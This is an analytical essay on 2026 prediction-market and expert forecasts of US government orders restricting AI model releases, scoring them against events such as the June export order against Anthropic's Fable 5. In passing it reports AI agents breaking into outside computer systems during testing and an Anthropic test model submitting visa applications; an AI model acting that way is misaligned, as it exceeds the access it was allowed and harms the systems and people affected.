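In early May 2026 the press reported that the White House was considering an order to vet AI models before release, and traders could then bet on whether Trump would sign one by a given date. Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026), an automatically generated market report, gives Kalshi's prices on 9 May as 18% before 1 June, 38% before 1 July and 55% before 2027. The before-2027 price had jumped from 37% to 66% on 5 May and dropped back to 48% the next day. Octagon AI attributes both moves partly to the government's new voluntary testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. This explanation is weak because it fits a rise and a fall equally well. Traders had also put only about $2,500 into the before-2027 contract.

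Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two days after the contracts with end-of-May deadlines expired. Polymarket's contract traded at about 21% in early May. By the end, some of its 668 traders (by Struct's count) were selling yes shares for a tenth of a cent.

It was less clear whether a voluntary review counted. Polymarket required a federal process for "reviewing or approving the public release" of new models, and the executive order lets developers decline the review. *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by...?* (2026), a copy of the market from 17 June, shows the contract for 30 June still unsettled and trading at 27%. More than two weeks after Trump signed the order, traders thought it probably would not count.

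The annual forecasting contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) had a stricter question. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* would resolve yes only if a federal law or executive order imposed a new safety requirement on a private AI company during 2026. The market probability was 37% in January, when only three people had traded, and 26% on 9 May, when 34 had. Between those dates, an automated account that had estimated the chance at 12% bought yes shares at about 31%, citing the reports of a vetting order. It also cited a Senate bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks, although the criteria exclude rules that apply only to a particular use or audience.

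The executive order imposed no requirement. Lutnick's letter did impose an access control, one of the requirements listed in the criteria, but a letter from a cabinet secretary is neither a statute nor an executive order. On 26 July, Metaculus still showed the question open at 21%, with 820 forecasters. Its decision also settles the Manifold market.

### An impossible set of dates

Most of these questions have a single deadline. The Manifold question on when a US national safety law will be in force has six, which makes it possible to work out how likely traders thought such a law was in each year. In December 2025, four people had traded, and the prices were these:

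| Law in force | Price | Implied chance for the added period |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 34% | 34% |
| Before 2027 | 49% | 15% |
| Before 2028 | 64% | 15% |
| Before 2029 | 69% | 5% |
| Before 2030 | 66% | −3% |
| Before 2031 | 71% | 5% |
| After 2030 or never | 34% | 34% |

Any law in force before 2029 also counts as a law in force before 2030, so the chance for 2030 can't be lower than the chance for 2029. But the prices imply a chance of minus 3% that a law first takes effect in 2029, and the last column adds up to 105% instead of 100%.

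In a market with active traders, someone would profit from the error until it disappeared. Suppose each winning share pays $1, and a trader buys yes on "before 2030" for 66 cents and no on "before 2029" for 31 cents, spending 97 cents in all. Only the yes share pays if a law takes effect before 2029, only the no share pays if none takes effect before 2030, and both pay if a law first takes effect during 2029. The trader therefore gains at least 3 cents. On Manifold the gain would be in play money and would come years later, and apparently none of the four traders thought it worthwhile.

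The price in the first row is also implausibly high. It should have been close to zero, because less than a month of 2025 remained and no such law was in force.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected a much better set of dates from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their forecasts of when the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

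The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and closed two days before the order. The institute decided the order did not count because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already been released. It said it would watch news about GPT-5.6 to see whether later government action qualified.

### How the forecasts stand

In the table, a dash means the figure is not known. "Open" means the deadline has not passed and no known event has settled the question.

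| Platform | Question | Reading | Forecasters | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and FLI | API restriction policy by 2027 | 2023 | 5 or 6 | 7% | No such policy known |
| Metaculus | US limits foreign access to some APIs before 2026 | December 2024 | 48 | 22% | No such limit known by the deadline |
| Metaculus | The same | October 2025 | 93 | 1.9% | The same |
| Metaculus | US bars all non-US API users, licences possible, before 2026 | January 2025 | 19 | 7% | No such ban known by the deadline |
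| Metaculus | Export controls on some generative AI software before 2026 | January 2025 | 74 | 75% | Depends on the diffusion rule |
| Manifold | Software export controls for frontier models by 2028 | November 2025 | 23 | 77% | Open, though disputed |
| Metaculus | Formal US veto before 2028 | 2025 | 72 | 10% | Open |
| Metaculus | Ban on AI agents in an OECD country before 2030 | July 2025 | 10 | 28% | Open |
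| Manifold | US safety law in force before 2030 | December 2025 | 4 | 66% | Open |
| Manifold | Licence to develop frontier models by 2028 | February 2026 | 21 | 49% | Open |
| Manifold | Federal safety requirement in 2026 (ACX) | 9 May 2026 | 34 | 26% | Open until 31 December |
| Octagon AI, on Kalshi | Trump orders review before 1 June 2026 | 9 May 2026 | – | 18% | No; signed 2 June |
| Forecasting Research Institute | US, UK or EU restricts a first release by 2030 | May–June 2026 | – | 50% | Open |
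| RAND | New export controls on AI chips, cloud access or weights, May–December 2025 | At closing | – | 5% | No |
| RAND | Federal AI regulation statute before 2026 | At closing | – | 1% | No |
| RAND | Export controls aimed at frontier models by 31 July 2026 | – | – | – | The June order doesn't fit the criteria |

The last three rows come from the forecasting platform of RAND, a US research organisation. Two of them are the easiest to score because RAND published clear outcomes for them.

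### Scoring a resolved question

At closing, the crowd on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) gave 5% to yes, and the platform settled the question as no. The crowd's Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, was therefore

$$(0.05 - 0)^2 = 0.0025$$

That score is excellent; a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, a hundred times worse. If the government had imposed such controls, the crowd would have scored 0.9025. The crowd did even better on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, where a 1% forecast of a new statute scored 0.0001.

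These scores make forecasting look easier than it is, because they use the last forecast before each question closed. When only days remain, it is easy to predict that Congress is unlikely to pass a major AI law in time. A fairer test would average the crowd's scores over the whole time each question was open.

A single outcome also can't show whether 5% was the right forecast. If the true chance of new controls was 20%, a forecaster who said 20% would have scored 0.04 when nothing happened, 16 times worse than the overconfident crowd at 5%. Over ten similar questions with one yes among them, forecasting 5% each time would still score slightly better than forecasting 20%, with a total of 0.925 against 1.0. With two, the average number if the true chance is 20%, the 20% forecasts would score better, with 1.6 against 1.825.

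The forecasters' score on the Metaculus question about software export controls depends less on their skill than on whether the diffusion rule counts, which is disputed. Their 75% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0625 if the rule counts and 0.5625 if it doesn't (lower is better).

### Were forecasters wrong, or asked about something else?

The forecasters' best defence is that their questions did not cover the kind of order issued in June. Lutnick relied on an existing export statute and wrote to one company. The RAND question on statutes excluded agency action, and the Kalshi contract excluded anything a cabinet member did without the president's signature. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered the right area of law and was still open on 12 June, but its criteria required controls that "apply broadly"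 and were not limited to a single country or entity. The order applied worldwide but bound only Anthropic, so it did not meet those criteria.

A low forecast for a new law can therefore be correct even though the government found another way to act. It would probably look for one because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, major AI legislation may take many months or years, so in the near term officials have to rely on powers they already have. The platforms asked about statutes and formal vetoes, which are the slowest route.

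The Trump administration had tried to minimise AI regulation until Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was limiting access to Mythos Preview. According to OPB's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), that announcement prompted the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures. Timing is therefore also a good defence for people who made forecasts in October 2025, since they could not have known about the announcement or the policy change.

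But the legal route was publicly known. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026), a law journal article published in January, argued that the Export Control Reform Act already allows controls on commercial AI, and the Commerce Department had been sending similar letters to chip companies for years. RAND's question writers evidently knew that the government could restrict a single company, since they excluded such measures. There was a reasonable case for the exclusion, because letters about particular buyers are routine and would have resolved the question over something minor. But it also meant that the platform had no forecast of the measure the government later took.

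The Metaculus question on API access gives some evidence that forecasters underestimated the risk itself. It didn't require a new law, and only its deadline kept the June order out. The forecast of 22% in December 2024 covered about 12.5 months. If the monthly chance had stayed the same until 12 June 2026, about 18 months after the forecast, the total would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.22)^{18/12.5} \approx 0.30$$

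or 30%. The October 2025 forecast of 1.9% covered only about two and a half months, and the same calculation gives roughly 6% by 12 June. The crowd had therefore become much more sceptical in the months before the order, even after allowing for the shorter time left. If the question settled as no, the October forecast has a Brier score more than a hundred times better than the December one, although the earlier crowd was closer to what happened in June. Still, one such event doesn't prove that the crowd was wrong.

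The LEAP panel had the most information because it answered after Mythos Preview and just before the order. Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, and named the European Commission's Article 93 powers, which would start in August, as the earliest plausible trigger. The first restriction instead came from Washington, under a 2018 law. Panelists who expected a late restriction argued that governments usually regulate a model's deployment and use, not its initial publication. The June order fits that argument, since it withdrew models already in use. These panelists also argued that companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary, but the order is evidence against that.

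At least one critic of Executive Order 14409 came close to predicting that the government would target Anthropic. Londoño told Fortune (2026) on 2 June that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. Ten days later the government acted against Anthropic under a different law.

On balance, the platforms' questions were a bigger problem than the forecasters' probabilities. No question still open on 12 June clearly covered a licence requirement for one American company's model, so even a forecaster who expected the order had no obvious place to record that prediction.

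## What do forecasts made since June 2026 say about another order?

Within a week of the June order, people were betting on how long it would last and whether the government would issue another. The known outcomes of the bets on its length help in judging how far to trust the same platforms' forecasts about the next order.

### How long would the June order last?

In mid-June, traders on Kalshi gave a 57% chance that Anthropic would restore access before 1 July, 67% before 10 July and 75% before 17 July. Polymarket had a contract on whether the government would withdraw its ban on foreign use of Fable 5 by 30 June. According to CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026), the price implied a 49% chance, and 93 traders had bet on the contract by 16 June, with a total volume of $12,650.

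The order could be withdrawn and access restored at different times. Anthropic could have brought Fable 5 back for Americans while the order was in force if it had found a way to check nationality. Instead, the government lifted the order first. According to Anthropic, the controls ended on 30 June and users regained access on 1 July. A question about whether the order would be withdrawn by 30 June therefore resolves yes, but one about whether access would be restored before 1 July resolves no, by less than a day.

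CryptoSlate had warned that partial relief could leave the bet on withdrawal in dispute. Officials granted partial relief on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. The full withdrawal four days later left much less room for dispute, because Anthropic, the contract's settlement source, announced it and Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed it.

Prices swung widely before that. *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026), an analysis by FutureSearch, which makes AI forecasting tools, tracks them through June. Polymarket's price for a return by about 1 July peaked at 73% on 18 June, when Anthropic and officials were reportedly working on a shared scale for jailbreaks. It fell to 34% by 23 June, rose briefly to 51% two days later and settled near 30%. Kalshi's price had also dropped to about 30% by then.

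Polymarket then added a contract with a deadline of 3 July. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* (2026) shows it at 99% on the afternoon of 1 July, up from about 24% a day earlier. All of its $50,500 in trading took place within those 24 hours, so the 24% may have been an opening price based on little trading. Still, anyone who knew a deal was hours away could have quadrupled their money, so it seems that few people outside the talks knew.

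A return for Americans only would have been enough to satisfy that contract. Manifold (2026) had a stricter question, which required Anthropic to restore public access for foreign nationals as well by 31 July. Its 28 traders gave this a 78% chance on 17 June. Polymarket also had a contract on the return of Mythos 5 by 17 July. Orrery (2026) shows that this contract closed at 100% on 1 July, although only approved organisations had the model back.

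The table compares some of these forecasts with what happened. "Outcome" is the result of applying each question's wording to Anthropic's dates, and a lower Brier score means a more accurate forecast.

| Forecast | Date | Chance | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: order withdrawn by 30 June | 16 June | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |
| Kalshi: access restored before 1 July | Mid-June | 57% | No | 0.32 |
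| Kalshi: the same, before 10 July | Mid-June | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Kalshi: the same, before 17 July | Mid-June | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| Manifold: public access restored for everyone by 31 July | 17 June | 78% | Yes | 0.05 |
| FutureSearch: US access restored by 1 July | 23 June | 29% | Yes | 0.50 |

FutureSearch's 29% forecast scores badly because Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the last day that counted. If the deadline had been 30 June, the same forecast would have scored 0.08. FutureSearch's analysis compares its forecast with Kalshi's price as if "by 1 July" and "before 1 July" meant the same, but Fable 5's return met the first deadline and missed the second. Another Polymarket contract, on US access by 30 June, stood at 41% in late June, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026). Fable 5 missed that deadline by a day too.

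### Why foreign users came back sooner than expected

FutureSearch (2026) made two forecasts of the return date. A direct estimate on 20 June gave a median of 2 July and a 10% chance of a return after 28 August. The other forecast estimated the date separately for four possible reasons behind the order, then weighted the results at 52% for political leverage, 30% for a real worry about foreign access, 10% for an honest mistake and 8% for a dangerous capability. Its median was 10 July. FutureSearch (2026) preferred this more elaborate method and settled on 9 July. The direct estimate was only a day off, but one event can't show which method is better in general.

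FutureSearch made its larger error about foreign customers, giving them a 5% chance of regaining access by 1 July and putting the median date in spring 2027. It reasoned that the order targeted foreigners, so readmitting them would require a real concession from the government, while Anthropic could readmit Americans as soon as it could check their nationality. A change to the company's privacy policy, due around 8 July, was supposed to make such checks possible.

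Anthropic instead trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique for every user. Once officials accepted that fix, they had no obvious reason to restore Americans' access first. Manifold's traders did better on this point, perhaps because they had not tried to infer from the order's legal form who would regain access first.

FutureSearch later graded itself and called foreign access its one clear miss. That grade is a little generous, because FutureSearch also claimed success for predicting a negotiated compromise, and the compromise it had described would have kept foreign access limited.

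### Bets on another order in 2026

Traders could also bet on whether a similar event would happen. All the questions in the next table run to the end of 2026. Five days after the order, Manifold priced a new binding US restriction on another American model at 52%. On 4 July, Polymarket priced the removal of the American public's access to another major model at 44%, according to Orrery. Narrower contracts covered Anthropic (Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?*) and Chinese developers (Orrery's *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model*).

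| Question | Date | Chance | Trading | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: new binding US restriction on a model | 17 June | 52% | 23 traders | Any US company |
| Manifold: legal mandate from any government | 17 June | 40% | 5 traders | OpenAI and xAI |
| Manifold: model limited to the US | 17 June | 24% | 9 traders | OpenAI |
| Manifold: delay or withdrawal under US pressure | 17 June | 20% | 4 traders | OpenAI |
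| Polymarket, in Orrery: another major model removed | 4 July | 44% | $5,500 | 13 named companies |
| Polymarket, in Orrery: another Anthropic model removed | Early July | 31% | $10,400 | Anthropic |
| Polymarket, in Orrery: a major Chinese model removed | 8 July | 22% | $24.63 | Chinese developers |
| Polymarket, in Orrery: an open-source model banned | 15 July | 17% | $261.55 | Any developer |

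No second order was publicly known by early December 2026. Unless one comes in the last weeks of the year, every question that requires formal action should settle as no. The July prices are also out of date for that reason alone. Suppose 44% was right on 4 July and the risk stayed constant through the remaining 180 days. With three weeks left and no order so far, the chance would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.44)^{21/180} \approx 0.065$$

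or about 6.5%.

Some of these prices were hardly crowd forecasts. On Manifold, an automated account moved the price of the 52% question from 50% to about 57% by staking 146 units of play money, and the price had fallen back by 17 June. On Polymarket, the 22% for a Chinese model was based on only $24.63 of trading in total. The contract on open-source models had a five-cent gap between the best offers to buy and sell, so its 17% could as easily have been 15% or 19%.

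The account that bought on Manifold put the chance at 70%. It argued that one qualifying action in about 195 days would be enough, and that the agency issues rules all the time. But that high rate of rule-making is weak evidence for another order like the one in June, because few of the rules restrict a model. The largest AI export rule since then, the chip rule of November, does not qualify because the question excludes controls on hardware and computing power.

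### Do the prices fit together?

The more events a question covers, the higher its probability should be. Manifold's question, at 52%, counts almost any new binding US restriction on an American company's model, including a ban on serving it in China or an order that stops a launch. Polymarket's contract, at 44%, counts only removals that cut off the American public, though its list also includes Mistral, a French company, and five Chinese developers. Even with those additional companies, eight points is a small gap given how many kinds of restriction count only on Manifold.

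The 44% is probably the less reasonable of the two figures. By early July Anthropic was preparing to collect data on nationality, which could let it comply with a repeat of the June order without cutting off Americans. The price also dates from three days after Fable 5's return, when traders already knew the government would lift an order if it got a fix.

One can use the Polymarket prices to estimate the risk for other companies, assuming that the contracts share the same rules. If the chance was 44% for all 13 companies and 31% for Anthropic, the other 12 must have had a combined chance of at least 44 − 31 = 13%. If removals at Anthropic and elsewhere were independent, the figure would be

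$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.44}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.19$$

or 19%. The 22% for Chinese models alone is higher than that, which leaves no room for OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. Such a combination is possible only if several removals tend to happen together. A likelier explanation is that nobody had bothered to correct a contract with less than $25 in it.

Manifold's traders seem to have disagreed with Polymarket's about which companies were at risk. On Polymarket, Anthropic accounted for most of the risk. Manifold's traders gave 40% to a mandate against OpenAI or xAI and only 52% to a US restriction on any American company, which leaves little for Anthropic unless its risk overlaps heavily with theirs. Polymarket's view is more plausible given Anthropic's quarrels with the administration, but its price came from after the crisis and Manifold's from the middle of it.

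### A delay rated less likely than a ban

The strangest pair of prices is 20% for OpenAI delaying or withdrawing a model under US pressure and 40% for a government legally requiring OpenAI or xAI to restrict one. The first question would count OpenAI withholding a model under a US government order, and it would also count a delay after a mere request. If both questions covered only OpenAI and the US government, the first should therefore have the higher price.

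The two prices don't strictly contradict each other, because the stricter question also covers xAI and orders from any government. But for both to be right, at least 20 of the 40 percentage points would have to come from orders against xAI alone or from governments outside the United States. There was some basis for expecting such orders, since Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked xAI's Grok in January and the European Commission would gain its power to request a withdrawal in August. Still, 20 points is a lot to attribute to them, particularly as the blocks on Grok put the legal duty on internet providers.

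Even on that generous assumption, US orders against OpenAI would account for the whole 20% on the looser question, leaving no probability for requests. Yet a request was easier for officials than an order and, according to the text of the looser question, had been their first step with Anthropic. The most likely cause of the gap is that only four people traded on one question and five on the other, and perhaps none of them compared the two. That is too few people to treat the 40% as an expert estimate of the risk of a ban.

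The forecast of a 24% chance that OpenAI limits a model to the US is easier to defend, because OpenAI could do this by its own policy. That would count toward this forecast but not as a delay under pressure.

### Did the GPT-5.6 request settle any of them?

Nine days after the date of the Manifold prices in the table, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Press accounts could support different answers about whether this counts as a government order. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* refers to "the US government's decision to restrict access" to the model. *The Shift*, from the security threat analysis company Recorded Future, says OpenAI limited it voluntarily at the White House's request.

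Under the second description, the request does not count toward Manifold's questions on legal mandates and export directives, because neither includes informal requests. It does not count toward Polymarket's contract either, because GPT-5.6 was not yet public.

The looser OpenAI question should resolve yes, because its author accepts a delay after a mere request and OpenAI put off general access for 13 days. The author also promised to look for something comparable rather than interpret the rules legalistically, so it should resolve yes even though the title uses the word "demands" and OpenAI did release the model to a few customers on the planned day. If it does, the 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, worse than any in the table on the June order.

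The request probably did not make GPT-5.6 a US-only model, because the partners got access as selected organisations and no rule by country or nationality is known. That answer could change if the list of partners shut out foreign companies as a group, since the question also counts limits by policy.

### What did more careful forecasters expect?

In June, FutureSearch (2026) estimated the chance that another frontier developer would receive an order restricting a model already in use. Its estimates were 12% by the end of 2026, 20% by the middle of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2027. The forecast covers more companies than Manifold's 40% question but leaves out Anthropic, other governments and models not yet released. The 12% estimate is close to the 13% minimum that the Polymarket prices imply for companies other than Anthropic, although this could be a coincidence.

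Its case for a low figure was that Anthropic was unusual. The company was in court against the government, while OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let officials test their models. The administration also reportedly had "no plans" for similar controls on competitors. The GPT-5.6 episode supports this reasoning, since OpenAI agreed to a limit and no order followed. It also shows that the government can interfere without issuing an order, so the chance of interference may be high even if the chance of an order is low.

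FutureSearch named a severe incident with another company's model as the main reason its figures might be too low. AI agents did break into outside computer systems over the summer, but the public step that followed, the White House Accord, was voluntary. Another reason was the Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House 369 to 22 and would give orders like the June one a firmer legal basis. FutureSearch also thought its figures might be too high because companies might hold back risky models themselves, leaving officials with nothing to order. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since done this.

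If 2026 ends without such an order, the later figures need adjusting. On FutureSearch's own numbers, the chance of one by mid-2027 would then be

$$\frac{0.20 - 0.12}{1 - 0.12} \approx 0.09$$

and the chance by the end of 2027 would be about 20%. The adjustment uses nothing learned since June except that no order has come.

FutureSearch also gave a 27% chance that, by the end of 2026, the government would set up a binding system of pre-release licences or tests. It had raised this figure because Anthropic and officials were working on their scale for jailbreaks, which could have become the basis for a legal standard. As of December, the review framework was still voluntary.

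The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on broad export controls for frontier models expired on 31 July, seven weeks after the government used export controls to take a frontier model offline. No known rule met the question's criteria, so it too should resolve as no.

Recorded Future predicted, without giving a probability, that voluntary reviews would become mandatory in practice and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would work closely with officials to avoid another surprise. If that is right, most of the questions in the table are about orders that the government will seldom need.

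## How can one estimate when the next order will come?

Forecasts of government action against AI models cover periods from ten weeks to several years, so their percentages are hard to compare. Converting each into a hazard rate, the chance per month that an order comes if none has come yet, puts them on the same scale. One can also make a very rough estimate from the record of past orders and adjust it for news since the summer.

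### From a probability to a monthly rate

Suppose the risk of an order is the same every month. If the rate is λ per month, the chance that t months pass without an order is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The probability p of at least one order is therefore

$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

and solving for the rate gives

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{t}$$

In early July 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 44% chance that US officials would remove another major model from public access by the end of the year, about six months away. This implies a rate of

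$$\frac{-\ln(1 - 0.44)}{6} \approx 0.10$$

per month. Simply dividing 44% by six gives 7.3% per month, which is too low. Six months at 7.3% each produce only a 37% chance of an order, because a later month matters only if the earlier ones passed without one.

Applying the same formula to Metaculus' 10% forecast of a formal US veto before 2028, made about 31 months ahead, gives a rate of roughly 0.003 per month. Polymarket's rate is almost 30 times higher, but this does not mean forecasters became 30 times more worried, because the Metaculus question is about holding a legal power, while Polymarket's is about an actual removal. The forecasts also come from different crowds, one before the June order and one after it.

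Changes in forecasters' views are easier to see within a single question. On Metaculus's question about limits on foreign access to APIs, the monthly rate implied by the forecasts fell by more than half between December 2024 and October 2025.

| Forecast | Chance | Months covered | Rate per month | Chance over 12 months at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, July 2026: another major model removed | 44% | 6 | 0.097 | 69% |
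| FutureSearch, June 2026: order against another developer | 12% | 6 | 0.021 | 23% |
| Metaculus, December 2024: limits on foreign API access | 22% | 12.5 | 0.020 | 21% |
| Metaculus, October 2025: the same | 1.9% | 2.5 | 0.008 | 9% |
| Metaculus, June 2025: formal US veto | 10% | 31 | 0.003 | 4% |

The last column makes the strong assumption that the rate stays constant. FutureSearch's forecasts for later dates roughly fit this assumption, since they imply rates of 0.016 per month for the first half of 2027 and 0.022 for the second.

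### Estimating a rate from past orders

Only one US order on record, that of 12 June 2026, meets the strict reading. No company, official or news report is known to have disclosed a second by 5 December. The Commerce Department's November chip rule does not count because it restricts hardware.

To get a rate, one divides the number of orders by the months of observation. The 48 months from December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to November 2026 give 1/48, or about 0.021 per month. The chance of at least one order in a year is then

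$$1 - e^{-12/48} \approx 0.22$$

or 22%. If one starts in April 2026 instead, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the same single order falls within eight months and the chance is 78%.

| Start of the count | Months to the end of November 2026 | Orders | Rate per month | Chance over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, December 2022 | 48 | 1 | 0.021 | 22% |
| Start of Trump's second term, January 2025 | 22 | 1 | 0.045 | 42% |
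| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 78% |
| After the June order ended, July 2026 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The count over all 48 months probably understates the current risk, because for most of that time no model had the hacking skills that alarmed officials in June. The count from April leaves out those years, but April looks like a turning point partly because an order followed soon afterwards, and choosing a period because it contains the event makes the rate too high. On the day of the order, this count would have given a chance of over 99% for the following year. The count from July gives a rate of zero, which can't be right, since five months without an order don't show that orders have become impossible.

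Even with an agreed starting point, one event gives only a very rough estimate of the underlying rate. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.025 orders per 48 months, where the chance of seeing any would be 2.5%, to 5.6, where the chance of seeing no more than one would be 2.5%. These limits correspond to a 0.6% and a 75% chance of at least one order in a year. For the eight-month count, the yearly chance runs from about 4% to over 99.9%.

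A second order would raise the estimates a lot. Two orders in 48 months would give a 39% chance per year, and two in eight months would give 95%. The broad reading already gives these figures if it counts the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. But the formula assumes that events are independent, and the order and the request probably were not. According to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic and two weeks later called OpenAI's chief executive to advise against even a limited launch before other agencies had approved it.

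The quiet months since July do help a little in choosing between high and low rates. Suppose a forecaster in early July thought that rates of 0.10 and 0.02 per month were equally likely. Five months without an order had a 61% chance of happening at the higher rate and a 90% chance at the lower one. The probability that the higher rate is correct therefore falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.61}{0.61 + 0.90} \approx 0.40$$

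and the chance of an order in the next 12 months falls from 46% to 41%. This is only a modest change, because five months without an order are not surprising at either rate.

It may also be better to count launches than months, since officials usually act in response to a launch. Between April and September 2026 there were at least four launches of models with Mythos-level hacking skills: Mythos Preview, Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. One order in four launches gives a 25% chance per launch, or less if other models belong on the list. At that rate, two such launches in half a year would give a 44% chance of at least one order. With no launches, the only risk would be to models already on sale. OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, so the risk is probably below average this winter and will rise when they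 start releasing again.

### What could raise the rate

AI agents broke into outside computer systems over the summer. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies disclosed more such cases in September, some involving government websites. Officials could now cite actual incidents in an order, whereas Lutnick apparently cited only a risk in his June letter. But the agents broke out during testing, so taking a model away from customers would not have prevented these incidents. They are a better argument for rules on internal use than for another order like the one in June.

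More capable models are a more direct reason to expect orders. In June, officials worried about what else Fable 5's safeguards were blocking. That worry applies more strongly to Astra, which OpenAI places at the highest cyber risk level in its framework. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping users develop new attacks on widely used encryption. A jailbreak of those safeguards could be much more serious than the one Amazon reported.

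Officials are also more likely to hear about such failures. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is building a system through which developers will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The June order began with a report that reached officials almost by accident, so a regular channel should give them more occasions to act. But the channel also gives developers a chance to fix a problem before anyone considers an order.

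A different kind of order could come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force. FTC cases often end in settlements that restrict what a company may do. In 2023, for example, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. A settlement that kept a model off the market until it passed safety tests could count as a binding restriction. Such cases usually take a long time, so the subpoenas raise the chance of an order in 2028 more than in early 2027.

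Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development in September, and Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Such calls make government limits easier to defend politically, because officials can say that the industry asked for them. They don't necessarily make an order against one company more likely, because a chief executive who wants to slow down can delay the company's own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

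### What could lower the rate

President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, has rejected a pause on more advanced models because other countries would continue to develop them. He also thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

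The task force has so far followed this approach. Stan cites a White House account that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force, but Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign agents, criminals and companies that misuse AI. None of this suggests that officials are preparing to take models off the market.

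However, such statements are weak evidence because officials made similar ones before the June order. Competition with China can be a reason to allow a launch, for officials who want American models to spread, or to stop one, for officials who fear that Chinese intelligence services will use the model.

Developers' willingness to comply is a better reason to expect few orders. A senior official blamed the June order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to concerns about Fable 5, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic disputes that it refused to fix the problem. But if officials issue orders mainly when a developer resists, the yearly number of orders is roughly

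$$\text{serious concerns} \times \text{share resisted} \times \text{share that officials escalate}$$

Suppose officials raise serious concerns about three launches a year and issue an order half the time when the developer resists. If developers resist in one case out of ten, the average is 0.15 orders a year, or a 14% chance of at least one order in a given year. If they resist in half of the cases, the chance is 53%. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how a government could interfere with every major launch and still rarely need an order.

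If a frightening new capability were enough to produce an order, the recent alarm over encryption would have been a likely time for one. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed for the quantum era. Two days later, the National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Bitcoin fell sharply that week.

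Officials and companies coordinated their public statements, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to publish. In a statement, Clayton praised cooperation and reminded the companies of their promises in the White House Accord. But the models had not been released, so officials had nothing to withdraw from customers. Cooperation will be harder if a developer wants to sell one of these models and officials think its safeguards are too weak.

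### Another US order

The US Commerce Department can issue a new order within a day by sending another is-informed letter, and the first one worked despite legal doubts. The most likely cause would be a severe jailbreak or a break-in traced to a released model. The chance of a new order therefore depends mostly on what developers release and how they respond when officials object.

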